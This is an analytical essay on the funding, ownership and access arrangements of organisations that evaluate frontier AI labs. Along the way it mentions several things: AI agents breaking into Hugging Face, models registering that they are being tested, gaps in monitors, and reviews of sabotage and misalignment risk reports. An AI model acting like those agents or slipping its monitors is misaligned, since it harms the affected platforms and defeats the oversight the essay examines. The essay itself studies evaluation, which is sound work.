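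Neither of Goodfire's two funding announcements highlights a finding that would embarrass Anthropic or OpenAI. This is weak evidence about its willingness to publish one, because its methods require access to a model's internals, and both labs keep those of their best models private. The tools it had released by April 2025 were for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download. In 2026 it published research on "performative" chains of thought and on detecting whether a model registers that it is being tested. These topics could be awkward for any lab that relies on reading its models' reasoning or on testing them before release. The OpenAI assessment is Goodfire's first well-publicised chance to report something awkward about a closed model whose developer gave it access.

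The funding announcements don't set out a policy on conflicts of interest. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but general rules might not address Goodfire's unusual situation. Its researchers have access to the internals of OpenAI's models, while an investor in OpenAI's main rival has had a seat on Goodfire's board. Directors have a duty to keep such information confidential, and boards often ask a director with a conflict to leave the room. Goodfire could reassure both labs, and everyone else, by publishing its rules for board discussions about OpenAI.

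### Scale AI's other customers

OpenAI was willing to work with Goodfire even though Anthropic owned a small stake in it. Scale AI's customers were much more concerned when Meta bought a large stake in that company in June 2025. Scale supplied labs with training data that people had written or labelled. It also tested models, and earlier that year the US AI Safety Institute had chosen it as its first approved outside evaluator.

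Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale, which did not give it formal control of the company. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on superintelligence but stayed on Scale's board. Scale said it would remain independent and protect its customers' data.

Google, Scale's largest customer, prepared to leave anyway. Within days of the deal, Reuters reported in *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025) that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year and was already talking to Scale's competitors. Labs feared that Meta would learn what they were working on, because the data a lab orders reveals much about what it wants its next model to do. OpenAI also stopped working with Scale, though it had started winding down that work before the deal. In July, Scale laid off about 200 people, or 14% of its staff.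 Its new chief executive said the company had expanded too quickly, so the lost customers were probably not the only cause.

A safety-tooling firm often has even more sensitive information than Scale did, including how to get past a lab's safeguards. If one lab bought a large stake in such a firm, the others would have good reason to stop using it. The firm would then depend more on that lab, and the public would lose an assessor that could compare several labs using the same methods.

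The threat of losing customers discourages owners from selling too much of a firm to any one lab, but only if they expect to stay. Much of Meta's money went to Scale's existing shareholders, who had been paid by the time customers left. A founder who sells their stake and takes a job at the lab has little reason to care whether the lab's rivals still trust the firm.

### Promptfoo after its sale to OpenAI

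Promptfoo is a clearer case of control, because OpenAI bought the whole company. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded it in 2024 to test AI applications, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot. Its software simulates attacks by talking to the application as a user would, records what works, and uses that to design better attacks. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* lists the failures the software looks for, including leaks of private data, instructions hidden in text that the model reads, and promises that a chatbot has no authority to make.

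By the time of the sale, Promptfoo had raised about $23.4 million and had 23 staff. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, reported that more than 350,000 developers had used it and that 130,000 used it each month. The Next Web, citing Promptfoo's website, reports that Promptfoo's users included teams at Anthropic and Google.

OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase on 9 March and said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. It promised to keep developing the open-source tool. Webster and D'Angelo made the broader promise that Promptfoo would keep supporting many providers and models. They also expected working inside OpenAI to let them improve security within the models themselves, which they could hardly have done from outside.

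The promises appear to have held so far. In August 2026 Promptfoo described itself on its code page as part of OpenAI and still open source under the MIT licence. That licence lets anyone copy and change the code, so if OpenAI dropped support for rivals' models, other developers could continue from the last version that supported them. However, they would have to keep inventing new attacks without Promptfoo's paid staff, because old attacks stop working as models improve.

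The change of owner matters most for Promptfoo's tests of other companies' models. Before the sale, its *Foundation Model Security Reports* included evaluations of models from Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek. In August 2026 Promptfoo still offered such reports, invited readers to compare them, and gave a command for running the same tests on a model of their choice. This is a real protection, because a reader who suspects that OpenAI has skewed a result can repeat the test.

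But OpenAI now employs the people who decide what the tests contain. Even in good faith, they could write tests that focus on problems OpenAI has already fixed, because those are the problems their new colleagues talk about. Rerunning the tests would not reveal this. New reports on the latest models from OpenAI and its rivals, using tests that outsiders helped choose, would be more convincing than the survival of the old reports. Even then, a report from an OpenAI subsidiary that ranks Google's model below OpenAI's will persuade few people who didn't already believe that Google's model was worse.

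### Acquisitions that end projects

A company may also buy a firm to stop its work. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for this in the drug industry. If a company already sells a drug, a similar one from a start-up would mostly take sales from the existing drug. The company therefore gains less from finishing the new drug than the start-up would, and may profit most by buying the project and ending it.

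The study covered more than 16,000 drug projects and counted a project as overlapping if the buyer had a drug for the same disease that worked in the same way. After an acquisition, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue than other projects. Buyers might have dropped some of them for innocent reasons, such as having no use for two similar research programmes. But the difference was larger when the buyer faced little competition or its own patent had many years left, which is when it had the most to lose from a new drug. The study conservatively estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions were made to shut down a competing project. These acquisitions were disproportionately common just below the size at which competition authorities would have reviewed them.

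OpenAI didn't do this to Promptfoo. It had an overlapping product, OpenAI Evals, but by June 2026 it was publishing a guide for users who wanted to move from Evals to Promptfoo, so if anything, Evals gave way to Promptfoo.

The theory can still help predict which work is at risk when a lab buys a safety-tooling firm. The lab has a reason to end work that mainly helps its critics, such as public comparisons of models or research into a danger it would rather not discuss, but not to end a tool that makes its products more secure, which it may spread much further than a start-up could. Economists can see when a drug project stops because researchers register their trials. Nobody keeps a register of safety investigations, so outsiders may not notice if a buyer ends one by giving the researchers more urgent work.

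Banning labs from buying these firms would discourage investment in them, because venture capitalists fund start-ups partly in the hope of selling them, and labs are among the likeliest buyers. Without that hope, investors would have been less willing to put $23.4 million into testing chatbots. A ban would do less harm to organisations whose main product is a judgement about labs, because they need less capital than a software company, and a lab that bought one would destroy most of the value of its judgement.

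## Grants, free computing and donations from lab employees

An assessor that sells nothing to labs still has to pay its staff, and many assessors rely on gifts. Unlike a fee, a gift doesn't oblige the recipient to provide a service, so a donor can't ask for a refund after an unwelcome report. If the gift is unrestricted, the donor also has no right to decide how the recipient spends it.

Gifts can still influence research, because most recipients hope for another one. The condition under which a researcher benefits from softening a report also applies to gifts if *V* stands for future donations instead of future contracts. Donors also shape a field by choosing which proposals to fund, before there are any results to soften. Researchers may feel grateful to a donor who supported them when nobody else would, which can make harsh criticism feel disloyal even if they expect no more money.

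Donations from a lab's employees are harder to judge than grants from the lab itself. Employees decide separately, so no manager can stop all their donations after a harsh report. Some may give because they think their employer needs watching, and a harsh report could lead them to give more. But employees also work in the same offices and own shares in the same company, so many could stop giving at the same time if they thought a report was unfair.

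### What the labs give

Labs often specify the topics their grants will fund. In December 2023, OpenAI launched Superalignment Fast Grants with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The $10 million programme offered academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. The suggested topics, such as using weak models to supervise stronger ones, followed the agenda of OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI disbanded that team about five months after launching the grants, so researchers who had built projects around its agenda had little assurance of a second grant.

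Anthropic runs a fellowship in which its staff supervise safety projects by people from outside the company. It paid fellows $2,100 a week when the programme began in 2024 and $3,850 a week for the 2026 cohorts, plus computing costs. This is a good way to train researchers, but a fellow who hopes for a permanent job at Anthropic has a reason not to criticise the company.

Anthropic has also promised far more for research on the economy. In June 2026 it announced a $200 million donation to support an economic framework for helping workers displaced by AI, starting with studies of the problems that AI adoption creates, as Fortune (2026) reported. DeVaan, a critic quoted in the article, wanted governments to do their own research on AI's benefits and harms instead of leaving it to the companies. This objection holds even if Anthropic never interferes with a study, because a company that pays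 for much of the early work can influence whether economists begin with retraining programmes or with taxes on AI companies.

Labs also support outside researchers less visibly, by giving them free use of models. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which labs charge) for evaluations, research and engineering. If an assessor had 40 researchers who each used $500 of model time a day for 250 days a year, the annual cost at list prices would be $5 million. METR could probably afford that, but a small university group could not.

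If METR paid for its tokens, it would have one less tie to the labs to explain. It would still need their permission to test unreleased models, and that permission is probably worth more to it than the free tokens.

### Transluce's donors

Transluce accepts donations from lab employees, while METR does not. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, discloses that Anthropic employees provided 32% of the organisation's 2025 revenue and OpenAI employees another 6%. These donations were all unrestricted. None of Transluce's revenue that year came directly from AI developers.

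| | Transluce | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Money from AI companies | Allowed if disclosed, none in 2025 | Refused |
| Donations from lab employees | Accepted, 38% of 2025 revenue | Refused |
| Paid evaluations | Allowed if disclosed, none so far | None |
| Free computing or model use | Allowed, and disclosed in the research that uses it | Accepted |

Transluce deserves credit for publishing these figures. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that three other safety nonprofits (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI) had no published conflict-of-interest policy on such donations. Transluce also accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control or put a line of research off limits. It counts money from the OpenAI Foundation as money from a developer, which closes a loophole.

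The percentages would be more useful if they came with the number of donors. If one Anthropic co-founder gave the whole 32%, Transluce could lose almost a third of its revenue by displeasing that person, a risk that would be much smaller if the money came from 40 engineers. The definition of an employee covers only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so the total would leave out someone who left Anthropic in January and donated the proceeds of Anthropic shares in February.

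The policy sets no ceiling on employees' donations, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could make them much larger. If Anthropic employees tripled their gifts and Transluce's other income stayed the same, their share of its income would rise from 32% to about 59%. An assessor funded this way could technically satisfy Anthropic's rule against financial dependence on the lab, but a sceptic might see little difference between money from the lab and money from its staff.

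The concern is almost the reverse at OpenAI, where Transluce has an embedded team, because far more of Transluce's money came from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, than from OpenAI's own. OpenAI could therefore dismiss a harsh report as a favour to Anthropic. Transluce promises to disclose with each evaluation whether the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees have given it money. Readers can then allow for either bias, though they can't tell how large it is. The policy also includes recusal rules for staff with a financial interest in a developer.

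### How METR's rule changed

METR used to be open to the kind of donation that Transluce accepts. Its founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, apparently in 2025, wrote that METR would take money from individual lab employees other than senior decision-makers, but would keep such donations below half of its funding. Transluce's 38% would have met that limit.

METR said in the post that it was raising more money because hiring was the main limit on its research, and the people it needed might otherwise work at frontier labs, where pay was rising fast. It listed donations from lab employees and free model access as examples of conflicting incentives.

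By March 2026 METR described a different rule, telling Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It added that in practice it had generally been much stricter and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. METR has since made the stricter practice a general ban. It tells donors in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

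METR can probably keep this rule because it has raised money from other donors. It says its first large-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, and it now also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation as supporters. A new assessor with two employees and no reputation would find it much harder to turn down a lab employee's donation.

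The ban on gifts made at an employee's direction covers an employee who asks a charity to pass money to METR, but it doesn't clearly cover one who gives to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR. METR names Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and the Astralis Foundation as supporters, and Transformer expected both organisations to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. Giving through a pooled fund is less worrying than a direct gift, because METR wouldn't know which employees to please.

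Some assessors do not see refusing payment as the ideal. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as they are in larger and older industries. Epoch AI lists its paid work, which includes model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. It also built a software engineering benchmark for METR, so an assessor can refuse all lab money and still buy work from an organisation that accepts it.

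### Donors who own shares in a lab

METR doesn't accept even small donations from people who work at labs, but it can take money from the philanthropies of people who invest in labs. Some of the largest donors to AI safety are such investors. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led its first funding round, and that the other investors included Eric Schmidt and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Tallinn.

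METR has some reason to treat employees and investors differently, since an engineer may have worked on the safeguards it is reviewing and an investor hasn't. The 2021 announcement also doesn't show who still owns shares. But an early investor could have far more money at stake than most employees, so a reader who accepts METR's reasons for refusing employees' gifts has some reason to ask about investors too. Transluce's disclosures have the same gap, because its 38% would not include a gift from a shareholder who never worked at a lab.

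Moskovitz is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, according to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). He was also an observer on Anthropic's board. In early 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit from selling the shares. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, confirmed the transfer but declined to name the nonprofit.

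The couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion given away by Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). That is about twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. In 2026 OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Here too, any bias would be against OpenAI, because the donor invested early in its rival.

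Coefficient also has personal links to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and asked its chief executive, Alexander Berger, about the impression that it was the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger replied that it definitely wasn't, and that Coefficient lacked the personal stakes of the other players.

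Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million that year from donors other than the couple's own foundation, more than double the previous figure. This makes Coefficient less dependent on one fortune, but many of the new donors may work at Anthropic.

### Does a rising share price buy silence?

The sums could soon be much larger. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, the corporate pledge would be worth $19 billion, and Transformer put the co-founders' pledges at nearly $38 billion. Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of their new charitable assets each year, listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could add around $40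 billion a year to American philanthropy.

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This seems right for the field as a whole. If the labs' share prices collapsed, many assessors would have to shrink, possibly just as the labs were cutting their own safety teams.

This financial link is a much weaker reason to soften a particular report. Suppose a foundation owns $4 billion of a lab's shares, spends a tenth of its assets each year and gives 0.5% of that spending to one assessor. If a harsh report lowers the share price by 1%, the foundation loses $40 million and spends $4 million less a year. The assessor's share of that cut is $20,000 a year, which would probably change the findings only of an assessor that was very short of money or very cynical.

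The assessor has more to fear from offending the people who choose the grants. These people might care about the lab's success or have friends there, even if the foundation owns no shares in it. Moving shares into a nonprofit, as Moskovitz and Tuna did, stops the donor from profiting personally, but it doesn't change who chooses the grants or whom they know.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism and the replies

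The most detailed attack on these ties, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), came just after Anthropic's listing. It maps the links between AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, whose open letter had called for meaningfully independent evaluators. The paper shows billionaires investing in AI companies and funding charities, the charities funding evaluators, and staff moving among all of them. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about the same ties if the companies were BP and Shell.

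Much of this is easy to confirm. Anthropic named its early investors, METR publishes a list of donors, and Transluce publishes its percentages. Guidelight, another member of the forum, says on its website that its chief executive, Page Hedley, worked at OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. But the links differ a lot in strength, and the pattern fits some organisations better than others. It fits Redwood well, since Coefficient helped it get started and still funds it. METR has a wider mix of donors and doesn't name Coefficient among them, although its list ends with "many others".

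Bak-Coleman's best argument applies METR's own rule that staff should consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of a conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman thinks many would, even when an investor's money reaches the assessor through a charity. As Bak-Coleman says, this argument is about independence in appearance. The essay gives no example of an assessor changing or withholding a finding because of a donor.

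Bak-Coleman expected defenders to reply that some billionaires had moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former lab employees had sold theirs or changed their minds, and answered that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. That goes a bit far, because whether a donor can profit from a lab's success is part of the structure, and a transfer like Moskovitz's changes it. Moskovitz has also said publicly that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, which one wouldn't expect from a donor trying to protect an investment.

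The organisations have said less. Some people involved in the forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, its standard of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026) replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives the hypothetical example of a father who invests in his children's AI company. When his son leaves to start an evaluation organisation, the father's charity funds it, and no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal the connection. This criticism seems fair, and the forum could address it by asking assessors to name their main donors and any shares in labs those donors are known to own.

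Curi reported that METR had answered similar criticism in September by saying it took no funding from frontier labs. That is true but doesn't address donors who own shares. AI companies and safety officials argued instead that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from labs are well suited to evaluating models. This explains the ties, but it won't reassure anyone who thinks the community shares the same blind spots.

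In defence of philanthropic funding, Berger told Smith that governments move slowly and have struggled to keep staff at their AI safety institutes, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves, so philanthropy has to pay until regulators are ready. Berger said an organisation like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without it. This is a persuasive reason to have assessors funded by philanthropy, but it doesn't explain why so much of the money should come from people who invested in a lab.

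### What sponsorship does to results

Bak-Coleman's comparison with drug companies links to some of the best evidence on the funding effect, the tendency of sponsored research to favour the sponsor more often than other research does. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. The papers compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

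| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |

If half of the other studies reported that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored studies did. The difference may be partly because companies sponsor trials of products they already have reason to think will work.

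Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, so sloppy methods don't seem to explain the difference. However, their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. The bias may come from choices that the checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival or leaving a bad trial unpublished. A lab or its assessor could make the same kind of choice by carefully running a test that everyone expected the model to pass.

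The figures apply poorly to AI safety. A drug company often designs the trial it pays for, while an Anthropic engineer who makes an unrestricted donation to Transluce does not design the research it funds. Such a donation probably has a smaller effect, and the drug evidence is more relevant to an evaluation that a lab commissions. Safety assessors also mostly look for harm, and the review's estimate for harms is too imprecise to show whether sponsorship matters.

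Nobody can yet repeat the exercise for AI, because assessors have published too few comparable studies. The nearest substitute would be to have two assessors with different donors test the same models for the same dangers, to see whether one was consistently more lenient.

### Which questions get money

Gifts probably influence researchers' questions more than their answers. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies of this kind of influence. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and found that industry tends to favour products and activities that it can sell. Seven used companies' internal documents, which showed how industries had reshaped whole fields by funding topics that supported their legal and policy positions. The other ten collected researchers' views and found that researchers were generally aware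 of the risk.

This evidence applies better here because it doesn't depend on sponsors altering results. A lab has an obvious use for research on monitoring its agents and much less use for research on whether it should stop training larger models. Transformer reported that Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing the labs. That may be sensible advice, but one would also expect a lab employee to find such measures worth funding.

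Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, wrote that groups such as PauseAI and MIRI were unlikely to get much of the money from Anthropic shares. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient might instead think that PauseAI's work is ineffective, and a refusal alone would not show which reason it had.

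Coefficient acknowledged part of the problem in October 2025, when it said that it held a large share of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked other funders to correct its blind spots. Anthropic's newly rich employees could do that, but not, as Transformer points out, if they let Coefficient choose the recipients.

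## Access to the labs and control over publication

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. Some assessors who have come in since refuse payment, and METR also refuses donations from lab staff. These assessors still depend on the lab, because it decides what they see, what they can publish and whether they come back.

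### The September pledges

Amodei made the first pledge, in an essay that called on AI companies to slow down. In the passage Gyges quotes, each frontier company would give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the company's finished models and how it trains them. Amodei said Anthropic would do this even if no other company did. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz. By then, NPR reports, details of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face had shaken the field.

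Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including one that Anthropic summarises as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. If that summary is accurate, the commitment is much weaker than what Amodei and Altman promised, since a lab could partner with an auditor and show it only finished models. When OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in November, it presented them as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well have met the Accord but appears to be retreating from the stronger promise. He hopes the pilot will be a step towards keeping it.

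Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison helps explain the evaluators' daily work but is misleading about their power. A bank can't remove its supervisor, because the supervisor has a legal right of access and the regulator can punish the bank. METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. Expelling METR, which Amodei named in the pledge, would do Anthropic some harm, but the company could narrow the next assessment or let an agreement lapse without attracting much notice.

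### What an unpaid assessor can lose

The condition under which an assessor gains by softening a report also applies to unpaid assessors, with *V* as the value of future access and *d* as how much an honest report would lower the chance of getting it. Losing access can be worse than losing a fee, because a donor can replace a fee but only OpenAI can let an assessor examine its unreleased models.

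Much of METR's work needs the developer's permission. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations and marks whether the developer took part. The evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were partnerships. Three evaluations from 2025 had no company involvement, all of them on DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR could presumably still test the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude without permission, but it would lose the internal evidence that makes its assessments unusual.

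Transluce is in a more delicate position than METR because it is just starting. It has agreed to a six-week pilot with OpenAI from early December 2026. Transluce says the two organisations plan a fuller assessment with broader and deeper access in early 2027, but haven't finalised the details. Transluce will therefore probably be finishing its first report while it negotiates the terms of its second, and its staff could feel pressure from this even if OpenAI makes no threats.

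### The terms compared

The labs have agreed different terms with different assessors. The table compares METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research with three of the four pilots at OpenAI. It omits the fourth, Goodfire's, which mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers. The entries for Anthropic come largely from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A dash means the term is unclear.

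| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Four months | Two assessments planned | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal data, the private risk report, about 15 interviews | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, pre-approved staff | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts, safety documents |
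| Payment | None, but free tokens | — | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing |
| Staff approval | — | — | — | OpenAI approves the team |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove any non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | — | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |
| Unreleased models | Anthropic can redact non-public details | Apollo can examine some | METR can examine versions from the run | Transluce can test at least one but can't publish the results |
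| Appeals | — | OpenAI's dispute process | OpenAI's dispute process | OpenAI's executives and a board committee |
| Right to disclose limits | METR can say whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether it mattered | Apollo can explain its conditions and how they limit its conclusions | — | Transluce can report refused requests and the effect of redactions |

The appeals process improves on informal negotiation. Transluce takes a disagreement first to its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, the OpenAI Foundation board committee that oversees safety. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so somebody outside the management team will see anything withheld from the public. But the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, and the process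 provides no appeal to a regulator or court.

### Short of an employee's access

Transluce says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". It promises to publish what further access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

Access to people is limited too. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Official records often leave out how people use a system. For example, a log might show that a monitor ran all month, while a Slack discussion shows that nobody had time to read its alerts. An assessor who hasn't seen the discussion won't know to ask about it.

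Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people. This helps when Apollo already knows whom it needs, but not when an employee wants to raise a concern without managers knowing.

METR has more freedom within a narrower area. In its first assessment at OpenAI, it will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities and change them as it learns more, but only within that run and the agreed access. The choice of run seems sensible, since the largest is among the most likely to contain misaligned behaviour. But the first assessment would not cover a problem that appears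 only in a smaller run or when staff use a finished model.

Transluce cannot publish its results on a model while OpenAI uses it only internally, and this may be the most serious restriction. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks can arise when a lab uses a model internally, long before release. If Transluce found such a problem, OpenAI and the board committee would learn about it, but the public would find out only if OpenAI chose to disclose it, or perhaps after release, when the warning would be less useful.

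Anthropic seems closer to keeping its promise. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes a six-person METR team that can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has also given the team company hardware and a workspace. According to the report's headline, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis, which is stronger protection than METR had in some earlier work.

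However, access is useful only to the extent that someone has time to use it. The assessment of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for a little over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. That is enough time to examine one question carefully, but far too little to check all of the company's safety commitments, which is what Amodei's pledge envisages.

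### Why the labs hold back

Labs want to keep commercial secrets from competitors and dangerous details from criminals, and giving outside assessors access makes both harder. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each has to trust METR not to reveal its secrets to the other, even by accident in a question.

Each outside organisation with access gives attackers another target. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. It deserves credit for disclosing the incidents, but a lab could reasonably cite them when deciding how much to let METR take off its premises.

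OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its external assurance work, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for the safety claims under review. That is a fair defence of starting small, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier, when there were also no standards.

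These reasons also justify limiting what assessors publish more than what they read. Transluce's staff will work on OpenAI's premises and on devices that OpenAI provides, so they could read more without more information leaving the company. Slack is a harder case because it presumably holds personnel matters, legal advice and business negotiations. Giving assessors only the channels that deal with training and safety would avoid most of this, although OpenAI's employees might then move awkward conversations elsewhere.

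### When an employee tells an assessor something

According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI officially confirms the information or Apollo has independent evidence for it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one of OpenAI's monitors didn't cover a certain internal tool for several weeks. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI does, Apollo can publish the fact as confirmed by the company. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If the records are missing or Apollo can't access them, it can report only that OpenAI wouldn't confirm something relevant to Apollo's conclusion about monitoring.

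The rule has a sensible purpose, since engineers can be wrong about systems they don't run, and a casual remark shouldn't become OpenAI's official position. Attestation could also make a report more useful, because OpenAI would find it hard to deny later what it had formally confirmed.

But the rule works worst when the information is embarrassing. OpenAI has much more reason to confirm that a safeguard worked than that it failed. When readers learn that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, they can't tell whether the engineer was mistaken or the company was hiding something. Apollo could reduce the ambiguity by publishing how many statements it submitted, how many OpenAI confirmed and what reasons it gave for refusing the others. Readers could then see if OpenAI was confirming only good news, without Apollo revealing any secrets.

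Attestation also affects what employees are willing to say. When Apollo submits a statement, OpenAI may be able to guess who made it, especially if only two or three approved people know about the subject. OpenAI has dismissed researchers accused of sharing information with METR, which gives other staff a reason to be careful. A company can have legitimate grounds to dismiss someone who passes on secrets without permission. But staff who can't tell an authorised conversation from a leak will tend to say nothing, and the assessor won't know what they withheld. OpenAI could easily promise, clearly and in writing, not to punish staff for honest answers to an embedded assessor.

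### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The OpenAI pilots are too new to show how their terms work in practice. METR's relationship with Anthropic has lasted longer. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and the terms changed during that time.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. This is useful because the assessor can judge whether the public version gives a fair impression of the private one. An assessor who sees only the private version might endorse an argument that the public never reads.

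METR became more critical in 2026. In May, it found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models automating research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, apparently in response to this criticism, and promised another review if the revisions included anything else that materially affected METR's opinion.

The October review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR staff (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment",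 and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reviewer can agree with a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. The flaws in the argument still matter for future models. If the risk is low only because the models can't yet do enough damage, Anthropic will need a better argument for each more capable model.

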